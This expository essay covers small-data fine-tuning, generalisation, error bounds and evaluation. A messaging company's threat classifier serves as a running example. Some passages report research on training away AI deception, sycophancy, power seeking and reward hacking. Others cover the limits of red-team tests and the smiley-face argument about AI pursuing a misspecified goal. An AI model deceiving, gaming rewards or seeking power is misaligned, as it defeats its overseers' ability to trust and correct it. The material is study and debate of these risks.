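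Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on the tasks themselves kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly as a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, so if going from 100 examples to 200 raises a score by a tenth, going from 10,000 to 20,000 does too, at least until the score nears its maximum. On this evidence, a model's style may settle after a few hundred examples while its maths is still improving after thousands. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier findings implied.

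This disagreement is partly about definitions. The original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "format", so supporters could cite how quickly a model improves and critics could cite how long it keeps improving.

### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. Take a task *T*, such as solving school maths problems, and a computer program *P* that answers each problem *x*. If *S* grades an answer, the program's score is its average grade over the population of problems:

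score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Now let the program also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information that the model holds about the task:

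I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can use a good model might need only a short prompt. The hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks.

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths. This gives an upper limit on the shortest length, since a shorter program may exist. Some programs contained a prompt with a few examples, others contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others contained a small set of added weights. They used the model itself to compress any text, so text the model predicts well takes up few bits. They did not count standard software libraries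 towards a program's length.

The messaging company's 300 training labels would make a short program of this kind. If the model could compress each message to about 100 bits, the messages would take 30,000 bits and the verdicts another 300, for a total of less than 4 kilobytes, plus the code for the fitting loop.

The programs in the experiments were also short. Without a program, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-weight model Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program hundreds of times longer, at about 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, and the largest programs tested added little more. For translation from English to French, a program of about half a kilobyte raised a smaller Olmo3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

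Prompts worked best among the very shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and added weights among the longest. Here, prompts, small datasets and small adjustments to the weights are different ways of searching for a short program, though the experiments with them had looked like separate arguments for the hypothesis.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, which covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model into an assistant. Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching them could take a very long program. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a new copy of its weights, to reach its best maths score of 58.4%. Olmo3, with 7 billion weights, needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best. After post-training, SmolLM3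 reached 82.8%, and for both models programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference. Post-training therefore raised the scores and made them much easier to reach. Some of this effect may come from practice, since the developers of both models had included training material for the maths test in post-training.

This account is consistent with the finding that performance keeps rising with more data, because the target score is part of the definition. A task can be simple at 70% and extremely complex at 95%. But this means the hypothesis can no longer be judged simply true or false, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also could not estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so the information a model holds remains unmeasured.

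A short program also doesn't imply a small labelled set, because the measurement covers only the finished program. Someone could fit a few kilobytes of added weights to a million labels, or try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that scores best, and the program would still count as short. Adding 151 kilobytes to the model is enough for this task, but we can't tell from that figure how many answers a person would have to write to find out what to add.

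### What newer models show

Small sets still work on newer models, although "small" now often means thousands. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 30,000 examples. They had GPT-4o write difficult questions as specialists in fields such as medicine and law, and answer each question several times. Another model then picked the best answer. Meta used more than 10 million examples to train its assistant version of the same model.

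On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, judges preferred PiKa's answers to those of an early GPT-4 33.5% of the time, compared with 24.5% for Meta's version. PiKa scored 32.8% and Meta's version 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, which adjusts for the length of answers. Training on 10,000 examples gave 31.0%, while training on 10,000 easier ones gave 21.9%. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than whether the team used 10,000 or 30,000.

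On school maths, though, Meta's version did better, solving 71.7% of the problems to PiKa's 52.8%. PiKa's 30,000 examples included little or no maths, so the result shows that general chat examples were no substitute for maths examples, but not that a small set of maths examples would have failed. The chat scores also need some caution, because GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and did most of the judging. PiKa did stay ahead of Meta's version on the length-adjusted score when GPT-5 judged instead. GPT-4o's answers also pass on some of what its developers taught it with far more data.

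In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The ten included deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in around 60 hours, and the best contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources. The model trained on that dataset scored 65% on an automated audit designed to provoke the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

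Published recipes for open models use between a hundred and several hundred times as much data at this stage. But the 2,400 examples were not solely responsible for the result, because the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some supervised training on relevant data. The agent also chose its dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which probably inflated that score, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours the agent was trying to fix.

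### Do larger sets give better results?

In their main study, Chen and colleagues set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the same kind of problem in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method with its own data, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The method was then scored by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged over several tests. The average was calculated so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one test. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers could work out the size of the main training set for 1,449 of them.

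The typical size varied a lot by problem, with a median of about 300 examples for social bias and about 2,800 for hallucination, which here meant making claims that a given source doesn't support. But within most problems, methods with more data didn't score better. For seven of the ten, the rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and +0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the larger set always scored higher.

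Power seeking, where a model takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage, was the only behaviour for which higher-scoring methods clearly used more examples. The lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530, with a correlation of 0.64. Hallucination had a similar correlation of 0.66, but the lowest-scoring tenth averaged 2,730 examples and the highest-scoring tenth 2,845, a difference too small to matter much. The correlation for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success, was 0.44 and was based on only 34 methods.

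This observational comparison does not show that extra data is useless. The agents chose how much data to use and also changed many other things, including the loss function, the filtering of examples and the training settings. If agents added data whenever a method was performing poorly, large sets would tend to accompany poor scores even if every added example helped. The 30-minute limit also restricted how much the agents could gain from a large set, and the sizes came from the agents' own descriptions of their methods rather than from the code.

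A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that one of those other choices, the training method, can matter a great deal. The researchers limited the training methods that agents could use to reduce sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. With ordinary fine-tuning and a nearly free choice of data, the best attempt closed 4.5% of the gap. When agents could also train the model to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself, the best attempt closed 18.7%, and with no restriction on the training method, the best closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model, but the differences are large, and no choice of data that the agents found made up for the weaker training method.

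To learn whether more labels would help, the company would have to vary only the number of labels. It could train the same model with the same settings on several random sets each of 75, 150 and 300 messages, then compare the errors on its held-out examples. If the error is still falling between 150 and 300, more labels are probably worth their cost. But with only 100 held-out messages and an error near 4%, chance alone moves each estimate by about two percentage points, so the company could easily miss a modest improvement.

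## What does a high score on the labelled examples show?

A perfect score on the labelled examples can be weak evidence that a classifier will do well in use, which is what the company cares about. A classifier that matches its training labels may do badly on held-out messages, and one that does well on held-out messages may still do badly in use.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a perfect training score does not guarantee good performance on new examples. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a category picked at random, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". An image network with about 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce all of these random labels. On new photographs it was right 9.78% of the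 time, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the real labels, the same network also matched all of them, but it got 85.75% of new photographs right.

The training score also doesn't show which networks trained on real labels will do better on new photographs. A simpler network with three hidden layers also matched 100% of the training labels, but it got only 52% of new photographs right.

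These networks can reproduce arbitrary labels because they have many adjustable weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d features each. The company's 300 training messages have 1,000 features each, so 1,600 weights would be enough. Even the linear classifier, with its 1,001 numbers, could usually reproduce any labels on these messages unless a penalty on large weights prevented it. The company can test whether its model does this by shuffling the 300 labels and fitting the model again. If the model still matches 99% of them, matching 99% of the real labels was no evidence that it had found a pattern.

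The same network did well with real labels, so the experiment doesn't imply that large networks generalise badly. It does rule out some simple explanations of why they generalise well. One was that a network of this design, trained in the usual way, could learn only patterns simple enough to carry over to new cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an explanation has to draw on something beyond the design, such as the structure of the data or the bias of the training method. Another was that engineers deliberately discourage memorising, for example by randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights. But without either of these measures, accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Researchers still debate why a perfect fit is so often harmless, a question that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the generalization puzzle.

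### Learning the mistakes in the labels

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still matched every training label, right or wrong, but their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had learned the real pattern that remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

Suppose the company's experts mislabelled 15 of the 300 training messages. A model that had learned the correct rule would disagree with those 15 labels and score only 95%, whereas a model that scores 100% must give the wrong answer on all 15. A score of 99% is little better, because a model that disagrees with only three labels still reproduces at least 12 of the mistakes.

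How much a wrong label affects the model's results on other messages depends on the kind of mistake. If a tired expert clicks the wrong button once, the model may memorise that one message and go wrong only on close copies of it. If an expert misreads the same slang every time, the model can learn the misreading as a rule. The company should therefore decide when to stop training by measuring the error on messages kept out of training, rather than aim for a perfect fit. It then needs a separate set of messages for the final test.

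### What 100 out of 100 allows

Testing the model on held-out messages shows whether it has merely memorised its training labels. Suppose an improved version of the classifier gets all 100 held-out messages right, and assume for now that the company drew them at random from the population.

If the classifier is wrong on a share *p* of the population, it gets one random message right with probability 1 − p, and *n* random messages right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

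(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 this gives 2.95%. With any higher error rate, a perfect score would be a less than one-in-twenty event, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 2.95%. That still allows about 295,000 mistakes in 10 million messages. (The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It is not the probability that this particular classifier is below 2.95%, which also depends on what the company knew beforehand.)

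The bound is roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Random held-out messages, all correct | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Mistakes in 10 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.91% | 1,391,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 |

Halving the upper limit on the error rate takes twice as many labels, and an expert would need 25 hours to label 3,000 messages. If the classifier gets 4 of the 100 wrong, as the earlier version did, the limit rises to 8.9%.

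Threats are so rare that a classifier that never flags anything has about a 98% chance of classifying 100 random messages without an error. The company therefore needs a separate bound on the share of threats the classifier misses. If 50 of the held-out messages were a random sample of all threats and the classifier caught every one, it could still miss up to 5.8% of all threats, or about 100 of the 1,700 in the pool. But a random sample of threats is hard to get when the company has to search for them.

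Rare kinds of message cause a similar problem. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the pool accounts for 10,000 messages, but the chance that 400 random labelled messages include none of them is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. The classifier could then get all 10,000 wrong and still have a perfect score on the labelled examples. The bound would still hold, because it allows far more than 10,000 mistakes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. If none of the model's 520 answers is harmful, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate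 only from 50% to about 44%. A test that finds no failures can therefore be almost worthless as evidence against rare failures, even when it is good evidence against common ones. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers need other kinds of evidence, including attempts to provoke the failure that would succeed much more often on an unsafe model than on a safe one.

### When the bound doesn't apply

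The calculation is valid only if the draws are random and independent, the labels are correct, nobody has adjusted the classifier to the test, and the population stays the same. The company's actual test set fails the first condition, because its messages came from a search for violent words. Even if the company chose the 100 at random from the search results, the bound would cover only messages that the search can find. It wouldn't cover "I know where your sister parks", which contains no violent word.

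Messages from the same conversation are not independent draws either, so 100 messages from 20 conversations may contain little more information than 20 messages. The same problem arises in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems. The method raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives the upper bound of 13.91% in the table. Counting the same data more finely gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.40%, but the paper treats this second figure as only descriptive, presumably because the 54 cases include some components more than once. It also warns that the bound doesn't apply to kinds of component missing from the test.

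Repeated tuning is harder to notice. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its classifier on the same 100 messages and keeps the best, and every version has a true error rate of 3%. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all 100 right. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score would still be misleading. If the company fixes the 20 versions before testing any of them, it can correct for picking the best by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which raises the bound from 2.95% to 5.8%. If engineers look at each version's mistakes before building the next, this correction no longer works and they need fresh messages.

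Wrong labels weaken the bound because a perfect score only shows that the classifier agrees with the experts. A classifier that avoided their mistakes would score lower. If the experts mislabel 2% of messages, the classifier may share their mistakes, and its true error rate could be as high as 2.95% + 2%, or nearly 5%.

A correct bound on the error rate can stop holding when the distribution of messages shifts. If teenagers come to write a tenth of all messages and the classifier gets 20% of theirs wrong, the overall error rate could reach 4.7%, even if the rate for everyone else stays within 2.95%.

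### How fitting can damage performance on unfamiliar cases

The fitting method can also affect how well a model performs under distribution shift. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning of a pretrained image model, which adjusts all its weights, with linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to its frozen features.

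They tested both methods on ten shifts. In one, the training images of bears showed black and sloth bears, and the unfamiliar images showed brown and polar bears. In another, the training set contained satellite images of North America, and the test set contained images of Africa and Europe. The last row of the table gives their proposed remedy, which is to fit the linear classifier first and then fine-tune the whole model from there.

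| Method | Average accuracy on familiar cases | Average accuracy on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Of the first two methods, the one that scored higher on familiar held-out cases did worse on unfamiliar ones.

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a pretrained model computes a hostility feature by adding two numbers, one for violent words and one for threatening slang, each with a weight of 1. The correct threat score is twice this feature. The labelled messages contain violent words but no threatening slang.

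Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns to multiply it by 2. This gives the right score for violent words and also for slang, because the feature already treats the two the same way. Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and adjusts both the multiplier and the weight on violent words. With small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and a weight of 1.60. Violent words still get the right score, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, so both methods fit the labels perfectly. But no training message contained slang, so the weight on slang is still 1, and slang gets a score of 1.25 instead of 2. The remedy works in this example because the multiplier is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and the feature doesn't change.

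Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for simple linear networks and found signs of it in real ones. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar cases slightly further than those of unfamiliar ones, and the two-step method moved both about 20 times less. Stopping the training early didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar test cases to choose the stopping point and step size, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

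The result holds only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With an older model whose features were worse, fine-tuning beat linear probing 71% to 66% on unfamiliar animals. It also won 92.3% to 82.7% on new photographs collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. The training sets had at least 20,000 images, so the experiments don't show what happens with 300 labels. *FACT* (2026) argues that the same reasoning counts against full fine-tuning when engineers have only a small, specially chosen labelled set.

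Later evidence is mixed. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods, including full fine-tuning and linear probing, by training image models on one style of picture, such as sketches, and testing them on others. They found no trade-off of this kind, and accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely tracked accuracy on the familiar one. The results may differ because they used a different pretrained model, since the quality of the features mattered so much in the earlier experiments. The company can't tell in advance which result will apply to its messages, but it could keep one source of messages, such as a particular group of customers, out of training and compare the methods on that.

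### Estimating a total from labels and predictions

A classifier that makes too many mistakes to trust on individual messages can still help the company estimate totals. Suppose the company wants to know what share of the 10,000 messages returned by its search are threats. It could use only the experts' labels on a random 100 of them, which is reliable but imprecise. Or it could count the messages the classifier flags, which is precise but wrong if the classifier flags too many or too few.

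Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older survey methods, combines the two. It starts with the classifier's average on the *N* unlabelled messages and subtracts the classifier's average bias, measured on the *n* labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(unlabelled message) − (1/n) × Σ [f(labelled message) − expert label]

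Here *f* is 1 if the classifier flags a message and 0 if not, and the expert label is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of the 9,900 unlabelled messages. It also flags 18 of the 100 labelled messages, but three of those are false alarms and it misses one threat, so the experts found 16 threats. The classifier's rate on the labelled messages is therefore 2 percentage points too high, and the estimated share of threats is 20% − 2% = 18%.

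The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(variance of [f − label] / n + variance of f / N)

which comes to 4.0 percentage points. The experts' labels alone give 16%, with a margin of 7.2 points. To reach the same precision without the classifier, the experts would have to label about 326 messages instead of 100. The gain comes from the first variance, which is small when the classifier is usually right. (These margins rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough when there are only four mistakes.)

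Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data that was already fully labelled. To show that more than 20% of galaxies in a large survey have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. The gain was smaller in other cases, such as a question about gene activity that took 764 labels instead of 900. In every application, treating the model's predictions as correct gave a range that missed the true value.

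If the classifier is very poor, the basic formula can give a worse estimate than the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable number λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ, the predictions don't increase the variance. The paper uses this method to evaluate AI systems, replacing the classifier with an automatic score and the expert labels with human judgements. The company could likewise have people rate 100 of its chatbot's replies and use an automatic grader on thousands more.

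The standard method requires that the labelled and unlabelled messages come from the same population and that the classifier wasn't trained on the labelled messages used to measure its bias. The company's 300 training messages therefore can't serve as the labelled sample. When labels are too scarce to set some aside, engineers can use a variant from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). They train several models, each on all but a different part of the labelled set, and measure each model's bias on the part left out. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more precise than using some labels only for training and the rest only for measuring bias.

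None of these methods identifies which messages the classifier gets wrong. The company can learn that about 1,800 of the 10,000 messages are threats and still not know that the classifier misses nearly all the threats written in slang.

### Sampling requirements as well as cases

An overall error rate gives rare kinds of message little weight, however serious they are. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose dividing the goal into many requirements and testing a random sample of them. They call this framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

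Each requirement consists of a population of cases, a loss function, and a maximum acceptable average loss. The company might require its classifier to flag no more than 5% of quoted song lyrics and to miss no more than 10% of threats in teenage slang. Slang threats may be only one message in a million, but the requirement to catch them can count as much as everything else. A classifier that does better than required on lyrics still fails if it misses too many slang threats.

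Engineers can train only on the requirements they have written down, so the question is whether success on those extends to others. Write *r* for the model's average loss on a requirement and *τ* for the threshold. The penalty is (r − τ)² if *r* is above *τ*, and zero otherwise. The misalignment gap is the average penalty over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements:

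G = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements)

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The company draws *N* fresh requirements from the population and makes another *N* random draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed. It tests the model on *k* fresh examples for each draw, where

N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε², rounded up

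k = 1/ε, rounded up

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln 80 is about 4.382, so N = 3,506 and k = 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples, which would take an expert about 584 hours to label at 30 seconds each.

Two sources of error explain these numbers. A random sample of 3,506 requirements may be unrepresentative, but except with probability at most δ, this adds an error of no more than 0.025 to each of the two averages. Testing each requirement on only k = 10 examples also gives a noisy estimate of its loss, and squaring turns some of that noise into an upward bias of up to 1/(4k), which is another 0.025. Each average is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and the difference between them to within 0.1.

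An accuracy of 0.1 applies to squared penalties, so the test may miss large violations. A model that met every training requirement but exceeded the threshold on every new requirement by 0.3, such as by missing 40% of threats where the limit was 10%, would have a gap of only 0.09, which the test might not distinguish from no gap. With ε = 0.01, the test would easily detect this gap, but the formulas would then require about 70 million examples.

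Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. It tests most requirements on very few examples and a few requirements on many. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. However, the second method needs fewer examples than the first only when ε is very small. With the sample sizes in their proof, it would need about 4 million examples at ε = 0.1, far more than the first.

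A simpler test in the same paper may be more practical, and it closely resembles the zero-error bound. The company draws requirements at random, tests each on a fixed number of examples, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. With 60 requirements and 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total, a model that violates more than 10% of all requirements by more than 0.1 would pass every test at most 5% of the time. If each test were certain to detect such a violation, 29 requirements would be enough. About twice as many are needed because each test is guaranteed only a 50% chance of detecting a violation of that size, though the actual chance can be much higher. However, a good model may also fail, since a model whose true loss is exactly at a threshold can exceed it by chance.

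These guarantees assume that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, that all draws are independent, and that nobody changes the model in response to the test. As with the 100 held-out messages, a team that uses the results to improve or choose a model needs fresh tests or a correction. The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the model is failing. But the method's guarantee covers only the training requirements and assumes that each round of training succeeds. It is still unknown how many training requirements a model needs before it will satisfy new ones.

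The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that there is a population of requirements to draw from. Somebody has to write the requirements, whereas messages arrive on their own. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, but acknowledge that it might miss the same cases as the model under test. If neither the company nor the generator produces a requirement about threats made in emoji, even a random sample of 3,506 requirements will include none.

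## Why can a system fit every example and still learn the wrong goal?

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving AI systems their values through examples. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines, to reward them when people were happy and punish them when people were unhappy.

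Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, objected that the examples would not determine what such a machine later valued. He first criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006 and developed the argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). In his scenario, a machine learns to recognise smiles from photographs, later becomes powerful enough to build almost anything, and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The machine matched every label on the photographs, and the smiley faces also fit the rule it learned from them.

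### Eleven labels and 2,048 ways to continue

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two small datasets. The first has 11 labelled pictures. Three smiles are positive examples, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are negative ones. The machine encounters the second dataset after it has become superintelligent. That dataset has 11 unlabelled pictures: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two molecular factories and two molecular smiley faces.

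Most people would want the machine to count only the one new smile. But a rule that also counts the two molecular smiley faces matches the first dataset just as well. All 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of dividing the second dataset are consistent with the first, because no picture appears in both. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine's choice among them depends on how it learns and the correct choice depends on what people want, neither of which is a property of the labelled pictures.

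With real images the numbers are far larger. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each new label rules out half of the remaining rules, so people would have to label every possible image to single out one rule from labels alone.

Suppose the company describes each message by only ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether it contains a swear word or names a place. There are then 1,024 kinds of message and 2^1,024 possible rules. If the experts label 300 different kinds, 2^724 rules still match every label. Exactly half of those rules classify any given unlabelled kind as a threat, so a learner that treated all the matching rules as equally likely would learn nothing about the other 724 kinds. To generalise at all, it has to treat some rules as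 more likely than others, which is why Yudkowsky calls supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

### The tank story

Yudkowsky also retells a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, so they collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all 100 remaining photographs correctly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

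The researchers in the story were right to test on held-out photographs, but a perfect score on them is evidence only about photographs taken in the same way. The weather was a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the wanted answer in the labelled set but not in general. This correlation was present in both the training and held-out halves.

Yudkowsky says that the story "might or might not be fact" and that he never found an original source. Versions of it contradict one another, and it may have grown out of a question someone asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story illustrates the problem well but isn't evidence for it.

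### Is it a failure of intelligence?

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He said that even simple neural networks can learn that distinction. He had also changed his proposal by then, and since 2004 had wanted machines to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions instead of using a fixed recogniser.

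Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiling human face from a smiley face. But a machine can represent that difference perfectly and still classify both as "smile". Any difference in pixels is enough to tell two pictures apart, while classifying them as a person intended requires knowing what the person intended, which is not in the pixels.

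If the researchers in the tank story had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photographs and labels. A slightly different learning method might then have produced a tank detector, and the researchers would have complained that the network was too stupid to notice the clouds. Yudkowsky argued that even a network the size of a planet would have this problem, because extra computing power adds no information about which rule the labeller had in mind. He thought Hibbard's revised proposal, which defined happiness by people's approval, had the same problem. The machine would also have to learn what counts as approval, and it might count tiny speakers that chirp "Good job!"

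The examples may also lack information that people will need later. Yudkowsky imagines labelling pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. No number of these pictures could teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support and the considerations that matter in such a case did not affect the labels. The messaging company would have a milder version of this problem if it let users share their live location. Sending someone a map of their own street might then be a threat, but the experts did not have to consider maps when they labelled their 400 messages.

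Hibbard's plan had another weakness that better examples could not fix. According to Yudkowsky, even a machine that recognised human smiles perfectly might force people's faces into permanent smiles. It would have learned the labelled concept correctly, and the mistake would be using smiles to stand for happiness.

### Does the number of possible rules matter?

Counting rules shows that some bias is necessary, but it is little help in predicting which rule a trained network will learn. Commenters returning to the post in the 2020s argued that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about this. Almost all of the rules that fit a set of photographs are arbitrary lists of exceptions, and networks seldom learn those when a simpler pattern is available. The image network that could memorise random labels got most new photographs right when it was trained on real ones, whereas a rule picked at random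 from those that fit the real training labels would do no better than guessing.

The commenters also pointed to what AI systems can now do. The post mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, but networks trained on chess games or positions now play well. One commenter asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces and reported that it gave the answer a person would want. Another objected that this proves little, because people train such models to give answers human raters like, so a model would give the approved answer whether or not it would act on it. The critics replied that training on ratings need not produce a system that aims at high ratings.

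When the post first appeared, Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had made the related argument that intelligence requires forming deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligent machine would therefore not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, he argued, though it could still fill the world with smiling faces if that were its goal. Yudkowsky answered that no object has a single correct abstraction. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell.

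Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of the argument based on language models in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separates two tasks: (1) producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form people can inspect and use, and (2) making an AI system pursue the outcomes that this function rates highly. Barnett argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, had expected both to be hard. GPT-4 could already answer ethical questions sensibly and follow the intention behind an instruction, so he thinks they should now conclude that producing the function is easier than they had believed.

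Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI systems never to understand them. According to Barnett, the MIRI researchers reply that their argument was always about getting a system to care. He quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda, which compares a system that understands human values without caring about them to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraception. Barnett answers that people can ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome and use its answer, whereas a system that kept its knowledge of human values private might lie or stay silent.

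Language models have made it much more likely that a system will contain something close to the concept a labeller has in mind. This weakens any argument that relies on the number of possible rules, because the intended rule is no longer lost among 2^724 others. But it might still be one of several that the model can easily learn. If a pretrained model has a good feature for threats and another for swearing, and the two coincide in all 300 training messages, the labels don't determine which of them the classifier will use. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

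### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained the image network ResNet-50 fifty times. The resulting models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied considerably on stress tests with altered or unusual images.

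D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among models that read retinal scans and photographs of skin. Copies of the language model BERT also differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, despite the same kind of fine-tuning. So the problem isn't limited to memorised labels. All of these models passed the held-out test, which couldn't be used to tell which would cope with unfamiliar cases.

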